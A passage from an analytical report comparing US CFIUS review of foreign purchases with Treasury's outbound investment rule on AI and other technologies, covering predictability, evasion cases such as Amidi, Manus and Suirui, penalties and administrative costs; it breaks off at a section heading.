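The Known Investor programme would apply published criteria to investors themselves. In his 2025 investment policy, President Trump asked for a fast track, based on "objective standards", for investors from allied and partner countries (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Gibson Dunn Discusses CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026). According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program*, Treasury began with a small pilot for selected frequent filers. It published proposed criteria in February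 2026.

Diaz Trade Law's *CFIUS Looking to Fast Track Transactions* reports that one proposed criterion is a record of at least three past filings. Others concern the investor's ties to sanctioned parties and adversary countries. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) notes that the criteria do not formally limit the programme to particular countries, although the policy focuses on allies. A trustworthy investor could therefore qualify even if a simple list of countries might exclude it.

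Participants would answer a detailed questionnaire before they had any particular deal in mind and keep their answers up to date. According to the law firm Milbank's *CFIUS Proposes Known Investor Program* (2026), this should make later reviews faster but would not guarantee clearance. Clearance would still depend on the deal because CFIUS officials can study the threat from an investor in advance, but cannot assess an American company's vulnerability until they know which company the investor wants to buy. For example, a Canadian pension fund with a clean record may still raise questions if it bids for the only supplier of a missile part.

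The filing requirement also has a drawback, because it would favour large investors who already know the committee. A new fund from the same country with equally harmless owners would go through the ordinary process. The programme was still a pilot in August 2026. In September, Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* that the government expected to introduce it in 2027.

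### Britain's mandatory filings

The United Kingdom combined the two models from the start. Its National Security and Investment Act took effect in January 2022 with 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, quantum technologies and defence. A buyer must work out whether the target's activities fall within one of the sector definitions and whether the purchase crosses an ownership threshold, the lowest being more than 25 percent of the shares or votes. If both are true, the buyer must notify the government and wait for approval. The law voids a purchase completed without approval, so buyers have good reason to make this assessment carefully.

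Officials then have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full assessment. Their test at that stage is much more open. They consider the risk from the target, the buyer and the type of transaction, which the consultancy K2 Integrity compares with the American concepts of threat, vulnerability and consequence. The 25 percent threshold determines when buyers must file, but officials can also call in smaller stakes that bring "material influence" over a company, as well as some purchases of assets.

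The AI sector shows that a self-assessed trigger still needs careful drafting. The original regulations covered companies developing AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A maker of facial recognition software could easily tell that it was covered, but a company with a general-purpose model would find this harder to judge, because its customers might use the same model to write letters or to find weaknesses in computer networks.

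In the year to March 2025, the British government received 1,143 notifications and called in 56 deals for full assessment, roughly one for every 20 notifications. It issued 17 final orders, which impose conditions on a deal or block it. Critics can reasonably argue that the sectors are too broad, since most buyers waited up to six weeks for an approval that didn't require a full assessment. Supporters can reply that a short wait is justified because it lets officials see risky deals before they close and gives buyers a decision they can rely on.

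American outbound investors have no such exchange, because they normally report a notifiable deal only after closing and get no approval in return. Treasury could copy the British design by requiring the report before closing and answering it within a fixed time. Borderline deals would then get an official decision, but investors in harmless notifiable deals would also have to wait, and Treasury would need enough staff to answer every report.

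## Predictability: can the parties know the answer before they sign?

When companies sign a deal, they commit to a price, arrange financing and often settle who pays if the deal collapses, so even a favourable answer from the government can cost them money if it comes late. They need to know whether the deal may go ahead, when they can close it and whether officials could reopen it afterwards. CFIUS and the outbound rule differ greatly on these points, and neither is better on all of them.

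### Guessing the committee's decision

A foreign buyer cannot know the committee's answer in advance, but it can look at past results. CFIUS counted 2,263 notices from 2016 to 2025 and only nine presidential decisions. Those figures understate the risk, since parties that expect a prohibition often abandon the deal first. The 2025 results give a better idea of the odds. At most 129 of about 170 separate deals, or roughly three-quarters, went through unconditionally. The 129 excludes the notices that parties withdrew, the two deals that ended in presidential orders and the 15 that needed conditions.

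The odds of clearance depend heavily on the buyer. Chinese investors filed 33 notices in 2025 and Canadian investors only 15, yet the Canadians accounted for more separate deals, so many of the Chinese notices must have been repeat filings. A Canadian pension fund buying a chain of warehouses can be fairly confident of clearance, while a Chinese buyer of a chip designer can expect a long negotiation at best. The uncertainty is greatest for buyers in between, such as G42, the Emirati company that wanted a stake in Cerebras.

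Treasury has said it wants to make the committee easier to predict. Export Compliance Daily's *Treasury Eyes Enhancing Inbound, Outbound Investment Programs* (2025) quotes Treasury official Michael Faulkender on plans to publish more about the risks that certain deals raise and how parties can limit them before filing. That would help companies anticipate the committee's questions more than its decision, which also depends on intelligence they cannot see.

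### How a fixed deadline stretches

CFIUS cleared 67 percent of covered transactions in 2025 within the first stage, which is 30 days for a declaration (the short form) or 45 for a notice (the long form). The rate for notices alone was at most 43 percent. Of the 207 notices, 114 went on to an investigation and parties withdrew three others during the review, so the committee cleared no more than 90 in the first 45 days.

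The share of notices that reach an investigation has at least been steady, at 55 percent in 2023, 56 percent in 2024 and 55 percent in 2025, according to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Half of the cases that closed in investigation took 91 days or more, about the full time the law allows for both stages. A lawyer can therefore tell a client with some confidence to plan for three months.

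Withdrawing and refiling makes even that estimate unreliable. Suppose that on day 80 officials tell the foreign buyer of an American sensor maker that the deal poses a risk, and propose conditions. The parties have about ten days to negotiate before the investigation ends and the committee may refer the case to the President. With the committee's permission, they withdraw the notice and refile it. This starts another 45-day review and possibly another 45-day investigation. The deal can now remain unresolved for almost six months, plus any gap between the filings, and a second refiling could add another three months.

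The deadline limits the committee's time on each notice, which protects the parties much less than a limit on its time on each deal would. The parties formally request the delay, but a buyer has little choice when the alternative to refiling is a likely referral to the President. Parties withdrew 61 notices filed in 2025, all but three after an investigation had begun, and refiled 51. In most cases they withdrew after officials told them that the deal posed a national security risk, because they wanted more time to consider the committee's terms. Clifford Chance reports that the share of notices that parties withdrew and refiled rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2024 and 25 percent in 2025.

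The committee's deadlines can also change for reasons unrelated to the deal, because the law pauses them when Congress fails to fund the government. Three funding lapses paused the deadlines for cases filed in 2025, for more than 120 days in total. The first, from 1 October to 12 November 2025, covered the whole government. The second lasted a few days around the start of February 2026. The third, from 14 February to 30 April 2026, affected only parts of the Department of Homeland Security, one of the committee's nine members, but still paused every deadline.

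For example, if CFIUS had accepted a notice on 15 September 2025, the 45-day review would normally have ended on 29 October. With the pause, it would have ended around 11 December, but the official statistics would still show 45 days. The law firm Wiley says in *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the committee generally cleared deals within its historic averages, which is true only if the paused days are excluded. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) want a future report to measure how much the lapses delayed clearance.

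An American investor under the outbound rule doesn't face this problem. Nobody has to approve a lawful deal, so a government shutdown cannot delay it. The investor still needs time to investigate the target, but decides how long to spend on it.

### What clearance protects

The buyer gets the safe harbour in return for the wait. The exceptions depend largely on the parties' own conduct, so a buyer that is honest and keeps its promises can treat the answer as final.

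A buyer that lawfully closes without filing has no such protection, and no time limit prevents the committee from calling in the deal later. By then the buyer may have merged the two workforces and moved the technology, so an order to sell would be far more damaging than a refusal at the start. The chance of a later review is small for most deals. The committee identified thousands of possible non-notified transactions in 2025, opened official inquiries into 62 of them and requested nine filings. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke nevertheless cites recent action on a semiconductor deal as a reason to study CFIUS risk as early as possible.

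The short form can also leave parties without a final answer. According to Steptoe's *Insights from the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*, the committee reached no conclusion on 11 declarations in 2025, so the parties did not get the safe harbour. They could close anyway and accept the risk, or file a full notice and wait again.

### Nippon Steel and US Steel

In late 2023 the Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed to buy US Steel. CFIUS reviewed the deal and sent President Biden a split recommendation, according to Hunton's *Nippon Steel Completes Acquisition of US Steel Under National Security Agreement* (2025). Biden prohibited the purchase on 3 January 2025, and Nippon Steel sued.

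Biden's order prohibiting the purchase reserved the power to issue further orders, and President Trump used that power to reopen a case that had looked final. As Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* explains, Trump gave the committee 45 days to review the deal again and advise him whether the companies' proposed safeguards were sufficient. On 13 June he allowed the purchase on conditions, and it closed five days later. The companies had agreed to give the government its golden share and to invest $11 billion by 2028.

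CSIS's *Understanding Trump's Decision to Approve the Nippon Steel Deal* notes that both presidents accepted that the deal might pose security risks. They disagreed about whether an agreement could address them. The buyer and the target were the same in January and June, and nothing in the public record suggests that the threat had changed much. The terms on offer may have improved, so the change of president may not explain the whole reversal. Even so, when the companies signed in 2023, they could not have predicted either decision from the committee's published factors.

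The case also weakens the idea that a presidential decision is final. A blocked buyer now has reason to wait for the next president, and a rival bidder can't be sure the target is available. The approval is also conditional, because the White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (2025) prohibits the purchase unless the companies sign a national security agreement and continue to comply with it.

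This deal shouldn't be the main basis for judging CFIUS, though, because few deals reach the President and hardly any involve a company as famous as US Steel. Politics can turn a ban into an approval in such a case, but the buyer of a small software company has much more reason to worry about having to refile than about politics.

### Where the outbound rule leaves doubt

Many American investors can work out in an afternoon whether the rule bars their investment. It doesn't cover a Chinese restaurant chain, for example, and it almost certainly prohibits investing in a Chinese company that builds quantum computers. The answer is harder to predict when it depends on someone's intentions, on how money is used further down a chain of companies, or on what the investor should have discovered.

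The rule bans investment in a company developing an AI system that the company intends to be used for certain purposes, including mass surveillance. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) suggests that investors may be able to judge this from, among other things, their meetings with the company before the deal. Suppose the founder of a start-up that sells face recognition software to shopping centres mentions at one of these meetings that a city police force is interested. The investor has to decide whether a remark about a possible customer reveals an intention. Even without the police, the answer is not obvious, because Treasury says that mass surveillance need not be on behalf of a government. Some terms are even vaguer, such as "control of robotic systems", which Rhodium Group notes the current rule left undefined.

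A numerical threshold can also require facts that the investor cannot get. Developers sometimes train a small AI model by transferring knowledge from a larger one, a technique called distillation. Treasury counts the computation used to train both models toward the threshold. If another company built the larger model and never disclosed how much computation its training took, the investor can only estimate the total.

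Indirect holdings raise a different difficulty, because coverage can depend on what the investor has reason to know about how the money will be used. Treasury gives the example of an American who buys shares in Company A, which is outside China but has Chinese subsidiaries doing covered work. The subsidiaries are too small a part of its finances to make Company A itself a covered foreign person. If the investor has no reason to know that the money is intended for the subsidiaries, the rule does not cover the purchase. The rule does cover the same purchase if Company A's prospectus says it is raising money partly to fund them.

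This distinction makes sense because the rule is meant to stop Americans from funding covered work through an intermediary. A careful reader of the prospectus can apply the distinction before signing. It is harder to apply when a manager describes the plan in a meeting, or when the company says only that it will use the money for "general growth".

The same examples show how much financial detail an investor may need. A company is covered if it holds shares in covered businesses that together provide more than half of its net income. In one example, two such businesses provide 30 and 21 percent, so the company is covered. But if one accounts for 30 percent of the company's capital spending and the other for 21 percent of its income, the company is not covered, because Treasury does not add different financial measures together. The calculation is clear, but the figures it requires may exist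 only in the target's accounts.

Not knowing the facts is sometimes a defence. According to the Treasury Department's summary of the rule, an investor counts as knowing a fact if the investor actually knew it, was aware of a high probability that it was true, or could have found it out through a reasonable and diligent inquiry. An investor who inquires properly and finds nothing may proceed, and isn't liable if the target turns out to have been doing covered work all along.

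But when Treasury judges the inquiry afterwards, it considers the questions the investor asked, the public and commercial databases it searched, and any warning signs, such as evasive answers. A written promise from the target that it does no covered work helps, but does not give the investor a safe harbour. Bloomberg Law's *Outbound Investment Rule Embraces New National Security Paradigm* argues that the "high probability" test forces companies to make subjective judgements and then defend them. Here the outbound rule resembles CFIUS, because an official applies an open standard to the facts of one deal, but the investor hears the official's view after closing instead of before, if at all.

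### An answer that no official confirms

Treasury acknowledges receiving an investor's report of a notifiable transaction, but the investor should not expect any further confirmation. Treasury can still ask questions or decide that the deal was prohibited. When the rule was new, the maximum civil fine was the greater of $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction. Treasury can also act to undo a prohibited deal or force the investor to sell.

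Mondaq's *Outbound Enforcement Has Started* reports that Treasury has been contacting investors about their deals. Treasury also examined the American venture capital firm Benchmark's investment in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore, though Rhodium Group says officials struggled to justify the review.

The rule is more lenient about later events. If a Chinese company makes furniture software when an American invests in it and turns to military AI two years later, the original investment normally remains lawful. The investor does not have to monitor the company after closing. It must notify Treasury only if it actually learns of a fact that would have brought the deal under the rule at the time, and it then has 30 days to do so.

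The U.S. Department of the Treasury has tried to reduce the remaining doubt by publishing answers to frequently asked questions, more than 50 by its own count. Some answers came late. *Updated FAQs on Publicly Traded Securities Exception to Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) recounts that banks and securities lawyers complained from the start that the exception for publicly traded securities did not clearly cover routine share offerings. Treasury clarified this only at the end of 2025, almost a year after the rule took effect. The answers are general information, and Treasury tells readers to consult the full regulation for any particular deal. The advisory opinions that Congress has ordered should help with individual cases.

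This kind of doubt gives investors a reason to avoid lawful deals. An investor who makes a prohibited deal may be fined twice its value, while one who passes up a lawful deal loses only the expected profit. A fund with many other investment options will often decline.

Over-compliance with the rule is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how often it happens, partly because a deal that an investor quietly drops leaves no public record. Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, which could mean that investors are avoiding even lawful deals. It could equally mean that few Americans wanted to invest in these companies, or that some investors failed to report. The complaints about share offerings show that the wording worried banks, but not that they turned business away.

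### When the rule itself changes

Treasury can also change the rules after publishing them. If it adopts the flat ban on AI deals that it proposed in October 2026, an investor who spent 2025 learning which Chinese AI deals were merely notifiable will no longer be able to rely on that knowledge. The proposal also covers biotechnology, a field that the COINS Act does not name. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime* notes that ending the programme would now effectively require Congress. The statute therefore makes the programme's continued existence more predictable, but Treasury still has considerable freedom to decide what it covers.

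Still, investors can see this change coming, because Treasury published its draft almost five months before the final regulations are due in March 2027. The law firm Wiley stresses in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) that the proposal would not retroactively outlaw purchases that were lawful when made. A foreign buyer with a deal pending before CFIUS gets no comparable warning when a new president takes a different view of it.

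The change could still affect investors who have signed but not closed. Treasury applied the current rule to deals that closed on or after 2 January 2025, even if the parties had signed earlier, with an exception for some binding commitments to funds. If it does the same in 2027, an investor could sign a lawful deal in February and be unable to complete it in April.

Investments made in stages are exposed to rule changes for longer. If an American lends money to a Chinese company and the debt can later convert into shares, the current rule treats the loan and the conversion as separate covered transactions. If the final regulation keeps this treatment, a loan that was lawful in 2025 might be impossible to convert after the ban. A venture investor who planned to put in more money at the next funding round faces the same problem.

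### Which parties can plan, and when

The outbound rule is the more predictable of the two for an investor who can establish the facts. Such an investor knows before signing whether the deal is allowed, chooses the closing date and doesn't have to worry about the politics of the deal. Venture investors gain most from this, because a start-up that needs money this month will not wait three months for a committee to decide.

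They also have the most trouble establishing the facts, since a young company has little history and few public records. For a deal close to the line, self-assessment is fast but offers little certainty, and the investor may spend years unsure whether Treasury will agree. CFIUS is slower and harder to predict at the start, but once it clears a deal, the buyer has a certainty that no American investor abroad can get for an ordinary transaction. A large acquirer may reasonably prefer CFIUS review, because it can provide for a long wait and a possible refiling in the contract but cannot easily insure itself against an order to sell a company it has already absorbed.

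## Evasion: what each model catches and what it misses

An investment can escape control in three ways. The parties may fail to report it, structure it to fall outside the rule's wording, or win approval by accepting conditions that they then break.

Both American regimes can miss unreported deals, because the government usually learns of a deal from the people making it. Restructuring deals to avoid coverage is a bigger problem for the outbound rule, since anyone planning a deal can read its definitions and look for a way around them. CFIUS's test is vaguer and so harder to plan around, although some deals can still be structured to fall outside its jurisdiction. Broken conditions are almost entirely a problem for CFIUS, because the outbound rule attaches conditions only to its rare exemptions.

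Self-assessment can also fail when the investor follows the rules. If a Chinese company hides its military work well enough that a reasonable inquiry does not find it, the company can take American money and the investor is not liable.

### A $92,478 investment that Treasury found

Amidi, LLC is the parent of Plug and Play Tech Center, a Californian business that invests in start-ups and introduces them to large companies. On 19 April 2025, a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled invested about $92,478 in Shanghai Qiongche Intelligent Technology, known as Noematrix, a private AI and robotics developer. Amidi failed to report the investment to Treasury as required. On 7 October 2026, Treasury announced a $200,000 fine against Amidi, the first civil penalty under the outbound programme, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining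 Amidi $200,000* (2026).

The fund and the company it invested in were both Chinese. The outbound rule covers such deals because an American parent must report a foreign subsidiary's investment if it would have to report the same investment as its own. The parent must also take "all reasonable steps" to stop a subsidiary from making a deal that would be prohibited for an American. Without these duties, American investors could avoid the rule by setting up a fund in Shanghai.

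Treasury attributes the discovery to its regular compliance and market monitoring, which could cover many sources. Its *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* (2025) lists other government agencies, public information, tips and the parties' own filings, and Treasury can also use subpoenas. Start-ups often publicise their funding rounds and name their investors, so an official might have been able to find this deal in a commercial database, without secret intelligence.

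The case shows that the U.S. Treasury can find a small deal with no American company directly involved, but nobody knows how many such deals it has missed. Treasury says it has closely monitored investments that may have been prohibited or that investors did not report, but it doesn't say how many there were.

The fine was also for a missing report on a deal that Amidi's fund was allowed to make. It was the programme's first penalty, so Treasury had not fined anyone for a prohibited deal in the 21 months before October 2026. The October 2026 proposal would probably ban the same investment, because Noematrix develops AI and the sum is above the proposed $50,000 exemption. Ryan Majerus, a former trade official quoted by the Associated Press, expects the eventual changes to be "more enforcement-minded".

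### Purchases that nobody brought to CFIUS

A non-notified transaction is a deal within the committee's jurisdiction that the parties did not file. Such deals are usually lawful, because filing is mandatory only for certain deals. But an unfiled deal can be dangerous whether or not filing was required, so the committee has to look for both kinds.

CFIUS searches commercial databases, news reports and classified reporting, and takes tips from the public and referrals from other agencies. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases and investigated 90 of them, which led to 62 official inquiries and nine requests for a filing. In two other cases, the parties filed after officials contacted them but before any formal request.

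It is hard to judge the committee's success rate from these figures. If most of the thousands of deals were harmless, nine requests may be about right. If officials had time to look closely at only 90, they may have missed dangerous purchases among the rest. To find out which is true, the committee would need to examine a random sample of the deals it set aside, and it has not published such a review.

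Parties that miss a mandatory filing have so far faced little risk of a fine. CFIUS regulations allow a penalty of up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater, but none of the nine monetary penalties listed on the CFIUS enforcement page is for a missed filing. CFIUS closed one first-time case with a letter recording the violation, because the failure had not harmed national security and had little potential to. In 2025 it made two formal findings that parties had missed mandatory filings, again without announcing a fine.

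A reasonable argument for this leniency is that a company that discovers its mistake will be more willing to come forward if it expects a letter instead of a large fine. CFIUS does receive such disclosures and is still investigating some of them. But if buyers come to expect a letter, whether they file will depend mostly on how much they fear a later forced sale. That fear is strongest for buyers that expect officials to object, and they also have the most reason not to file.

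### Suirui and Jupiter Systems

The committee's slowest known case to go from an unfiled deal to court began in 2020, when the Chinese company Suirui Group bought Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video communications equipment, and neither company filed a notice. Jupiter's customers included the US government, and its products were part of critical military and infrastructure systems. The government later argued that someone could tamper with those products to access data or damage the systems around them.

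Officials identified the purchase for review in March 2024, roughly four years after it closed. President Trump ordered Suirui to sell in July 2025. The company obtained at least two extensions and still did not sell, according to National Law Review's *Unsheathing its Sword* (2026). On 9 February 2026 the government sued in the federal district court in Washington, the first time it had gone to court to enforce a divestment order. It asked the court to transfer Jupiter's assets to an independent fiduciary, who would hold them until a final sale.

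The case supports the view that CFIUS can act on a deal long after it closes, even under a different president. It also shows how little a late review can protect. Suirui owned Jupiter for about four years before the committee took up the purchase, and still owned it nearly two years after that. If Suirui had copied designs or altered products in that time, a court order in 2026 could not have undone the damage. There is no public evidence that it did either, and the government's case rested on what could happen.

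A forced sale is at least a practical remedy in such a case, because Jupiter is in the United States and a court can put someone else in charge of it. The outbound rule also lets Treasury void a prohibited deal or compel the investor to sell. But the company that received the money is abroad, and selling the shares doesn't take back the advice, introductions and reputation that the American investor supplied. Outbound control therefore depends more on stopping a deal before it closes, although the current rule requires investors to report a notifiable deal only after it closes.

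### Benchmark, Manus and the move to Singapore

Manus became known in 2025 for an AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. By May 2025 Treasury was examining Benchmark's investment in the company. Rhodium Group notes that Treasury struggled to justify the review because Manus had moved its legal home from China to Singapore.

The outbound rule covers only companies that have specified ties to a country of concern and also do listed work. The move weakened those ties. It was also debatable whether the company did listed work, because the rule applies to companies that develop AI systems and the agent relied heavily on other companies' models. An investor could therefore have argued that the deal met neither condition, even if Chinese engineers had done much of the work.

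Treasury has not announced a finding against Benchmark. It can't have fined the firm before October 2026, because the Amidi penalty was its first. The lack of a finding doesn't prove the investment was lawful. Nothing public shows that Manus moved to avoid the American rule, either. A company may prefer Singapore because it wants foreign customers, or because its AI model suppliers do not serve China.

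Mixed motives make evasion hard to prove. The outbound rule prohibits any action taken to evade or avoid its bans, and Treasury can penalise anyone who takes one. If an email shows that a founder opened a Singapore office only to get past the rule, Treasury has a strong case. But if the founder also hired a sales team there and moved the managers, officials have to decide whether the reorganisation was meant to avoid the law or was an ordinary business decision with the same result.

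The American technology company Meta agreed to buy Manus, but China blocked the acquisition in April 2026, according to *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026). *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (Cheng, 2026) reports that new Chinese regulations on outbound investment took effect on 1 July. Under these regulations, companies have to consider where their staff work and where they developed their technology, as well as where they are incorporated, according to *China’s New Outbound Investment Regulations and Their Impact on Singapore* (China Money Network, 2026).

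The move made the company hard for Treasury to reach but did not put it beyond Beijing's control. This is some evidence that officials with wide discretion are harder to avoid by relocating. But China had authority over people and technology within its own borders, while Treasury had authority over an American investor and had to show that a company in Singapore counted as Chinese.

### Closing the gap with broader words

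The October 2026 proposal would make the same move much less useful. It widens "principal place of business" to include the place where a company carries out its main business activities, whatever address it gives as its headquarters. A start-up with a registered office in Singapore and its engineers in Beijing could then count as Chinese. Rhodium Group thinks Treasury probably wrote this change to prevent another Manus.

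The proposal also covers any company under the "control or direction" of a Chinese government body, company, citizen or permanent resident. The ability to direct management through voting shares, a contract or some other means would be enough. If a founder moved the whole staff to Singapore but remained a Chinese citizen and kept running the company, the rule would probably still cover it. To escape the rule, the company would have to change who runs it, which most founders would resist far more than relocating.

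The argument over whether Manus develops AI would also become weaker. The proposal's definition of an AI system includes anything that runs on a model, and Rhodium Group gives agent software as one example. WilmerHale explains that the ban would replace the present criteria, which are based on end use and training compute (the number of operations used to train a model). A flat ban would have no compute threshold, so a company could no longer avoid a ban by training a slightly smaller model.

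With these changes, Treasury would reduce evasion by making the rule broader and less precise, which would take away some of the predictability that is the main attraction of self-assessment. Suppose a Chinese citizen has lived in Singapore for 15 years and founds an AI company there with local staff and no business in China. The direction test might still cover the company, although an American investment in it might do little for China. If a company has its engineers in two countries and its customers in a third, investors may disagree about where its main activities are.

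New ways to evade the rules may also appear. An investor could try to use the $50,000 exemption by splitting a $90,000 investment into two payments, unless Treasury counts them together. The proposal does more about Americans who hold senior posts at foreign firms. An American partner at a European fund, for example, must already stay out of directing deals that would be prohibited for an American. The proposal would also require the partner to report to Treasury any notifiable deal they knowingly direct.

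CFIUS is harder to evade by changing where a company is incorporated, so a foreign buyer gains little by forming an American company to make the purchase. According to Troutman Pepper Locke, CFIUS treats a company incorporated in the United States as foreign if foreign nationals control it, and a recent case shows that even a small, completed deal in specialised chips can be unwound.

The committee's jurisdiction still has limits. G42 and Cerebras tried to use one of them when they changed a planned stake to non-voting shares and argued that the deal no longer needed review. Restructuring a deal defeats a control when it leaves the risk unchanged, but it isn't necessarily harmful. If the committee worries that a foreign investor will influence a company, and the investor gives up its votes and its access to technical information to avoid a review, the rule has removed much of the danger without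 any official making a decision. The same would be true of a Chinese company that gave up military work to attract American investors.

### Conditions broken after approval

In 2018 T-Mobile signed a national security agreement, a type of mitigation agreement, as part of its merger with Sprint, because the combined company would have foreign owners. Between August 2020 and June 2021 it failed to prevent unauthorised access to certain sensitive data, and it did not report some of the incidents promptly. CFIUS found that the violations harmed national security and that the late reports delayed its efforts to limit the damage. T-Mobile paid $60 million. According to Holland & Knight (2024), the enforcement action, announced on 14 August 2024, was the committee's largest.

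The other penalties that CFIUS lists were much smaller.

| Year | Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Repeated breaches, including missing security policies and inadequate reports | $1 million |
| 2019 | Failure to restrict and monitor access to protected data | $750,000 |
| 2023 | Missed deadline to sell a foreign stake | $100,000 |
| 2023 | Missed deadline to sell a foreign stake, in another case | $200,000 |
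| 2023 | Website twice lacked a required statement of foreign ownership | $990,000 |
| 2024 | Forged documents and other false statements in a filing | $1.25 million |
| 2024 | Removal of all independent directors | $8.5 million |
| 2024 | Sensitive assets not moved to a protected subsidiary | $18 million |
| 2024 | T-Mobile: unauthorised access to data and late reports | $60 million |

Eight of the nine penalties were for breaking an agreement, condition or order, and one was for false statements in a filing. T-Mobile's penalty makes up about two-thirds of the roughly $91 million total. The list leaves out breaches that officials settled without a penalty or never found.

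The removal of the directors is the most troubling case for anyone relying on conditions. The company's majority shareholders organised it, leaving the post of security director vacant and the board's government security committee unable to work. The security director and the committee were responsible for overseeing compliance with the agreement, so the breach also made further breaches harder to find. CFIUS was already looking into whether the company had improperly transferred intellectual property to others.

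Most of the violations in the table left evidence that an outsider could check, such as an empty board seat, a missing statement on a website or a sale that had not happened. Companies may mainly break conditions of this kind, or monitors may equally be missing the breaches that leave no such evidence.

T-Mobile's case also shows how long enforcement can take. CFIUS sent its initial notice of penalty in 2023, at least 18 months after the last violation, and resolved the case in 2024. A rule that took effect that December raised the maximum penalties and expanded the information officials can demand. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Penalties and Stronger Enforcement Authorities on Foreign Investment in U.S.* quotes a Treasury official who described the change as giving the system "a sharper scalpel".

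An outbound investor can't violate a negotiated agreement, because the outbound rule doesn't provide for one. Where the rule bans a deal, it protects the country more than a broken agreement would, but where it only requires the investor to report the deal, even a badly kept agreement might have protected the country more.

### How likely does detection have to be?

The maximum civil fine under the outbound rule is twice the deal's value or a fixed sum, whichever is greater, and Treasury raised the fixed sum with inflation to $377,700 for 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Inflates Fines for Shady Tech Investments in Risky Nations* (2025). That figure applied until 14 January 2026. It is the larger amount only for investments below $188,850, such as Amidi's.

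An illustrative calculation shows what such a fine can do. Suppose an investor is considering a prohibited deal worth $75 million and expects to gain $22.5 million from it, or 30 percent. The maximum fine is $150 million. If the investor cares only about money and would keep the gain even if caught, the fine deters the deal when

chance of being caught × $150 million > $22.5 million,

which means a chance above 15 percent. If Treasury also forced a sale that wiped out the gain, the investor would have $172.5 million at stake, and a chance of about 13 percent would be enough.

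How likely detection must be to deter a violation depends heavily on the size of the fine. Treasury fined Amidi about 53 percent of the 2025 maximum. At the same fraction, the fine on the $75 million deal would be about $79 million, and the chance of being caught would have to exceed 28 percent. Treasury weighs factors such as intent, concealment and harm to national security, so it might well fine a deliberate $75 million violation more heavily than a missing report on a small one. Investors have little basis for predicting the fine because there has been only one penalty so far.

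Expected profit matters just as much, because the fine depends on the sum invested, not on what the investor hopes to earn. At the maximum fine, the chance of detection needed to deter a deal is half the expected return. A 50 percent chance of being caught would deter an investor who expects to double the money. Even certain detection would not deter one who expects to triple it, unless Treasury also took away the gain. Venture investors sometimes hope for such returns, though their average across many start-ups is far lower.

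The calculation probably overstates the temptation, because an investor who gives up a prohibited deal can put the money somewhere else. If a lawful investment would earn $15 million, the prohibited one offers only $7.5 million more, and a 5 percent chance of the maximum fine would be enough to deter the investor. Treasury can also refer a suspected crime to the Justice Department, and a fund known for breaking national security law may struggle to raise money again.

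Nobody outside the government knows whether the chance of detection is 5 percent or 50 percent. Treasury can raise it by searching for unreported deals, which the COINS Act now requires, and by encouraging people to come forward. Under its guidance, timely self-disclosure can reduce a penalty. A company usually loses that benefit if a third party has already told the government, or if an employee discloses the deal without senior management's authorization. This gives anyone who took part in a concealed deal a reason to disclose it before a colleague reports it through the tips line.

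Failing to report a lawful deal is a different decision, because it usually saves the investor little more than the cost of preparing the form. If that cost were $20,000, a 10 percent chance of a $200,000 fine would cancel the saving. Investors who miss such a report may therefore have misread the rule or not known what a subsidiary was doing. A clear explanation of who must report would probably do more to help them comply than a larger fine.

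## Administrative load: who does the work and who pays

Under either regime, someone has to read the law, establish the facts of a deal and decide how the law applies. Under the outbound rule, the investor pays for most of this work. In a CFIUS case, the parties prepare the file and officials from several agencies examine it, partly at the parties' expense. The outbound rule costs the government less in total, but may not be cheaper once investors' costs are included.

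### When a precise rule pays for itself

The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that a rule costs more to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to study a whole class of cases before any of them arises. A standard costs more to apply, because people have to predict how it will apply to them, and an official or judge may then have to decide. Lawmakers write a law once, but the cost of applying it recurs with every case, so a rule is worth writing when the same question comes up often.

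The break-even point is

number of cases = extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving per case.

Suppose a detailed rule costs $10 million more to write than a vague standard, but each case costs $20,000 to decide under the rule and $60,000 under the standard. The rule saves $40,000 per case, so it recovers its extra cost after 250 cases. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the number of cases matters. A regime with 50 cases a year would take five years to recover the cost, and one with 500 would take six months.

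Only cases that raise the same question count towards the 250. CFIUS reviews many kinds of businesses, and the largest category in its *Annual Report to Congress*, computer systems design, had only 20 notices in 2025. At that rate, a rule written just for those companies would take more than 12 years to break even, and the buyers would still differ in ways the rule might miss. Kaplow's argument therefore supports a standard for most of CFIUS's work, even though CFIUS handles many cases.

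A rule also has to last long enough to justify its cost. Treasury's first regulation will have lasted only a little over two years if its replacement arrives on time in March 2027. Much of the original drafting will survive, but investors will have to learn the new parts, and any definition that Treasury drops will produce no further savings.

A rule that is easier to apply can also cover more harmless deals. In 2024 the U.S. Department of the Treasury considered two exceptions for Americans who invest passively in foreign funds. One depended on several signs of influence over the fund, and the other exempted commitments of up to $1 million. Treasury expected the dollar limit to be easier to follow but to leave more investments subject to the rule. It set the final limit at $2 million and also exempted investors who get a binding promise that the fund will not use their money for covered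 deals.

Kaplow's comparison concerns the wording of the law, but self-assessment adds another cost because investors may repeat one another's work. If five American funds consider the same Chinese start-up, five sets of lawyers may ask it the same questions about its customers and training runs. A precise rule makes each inquiry cheaper but doesn't prevent this duplication.

### Fifty-seven reports a year

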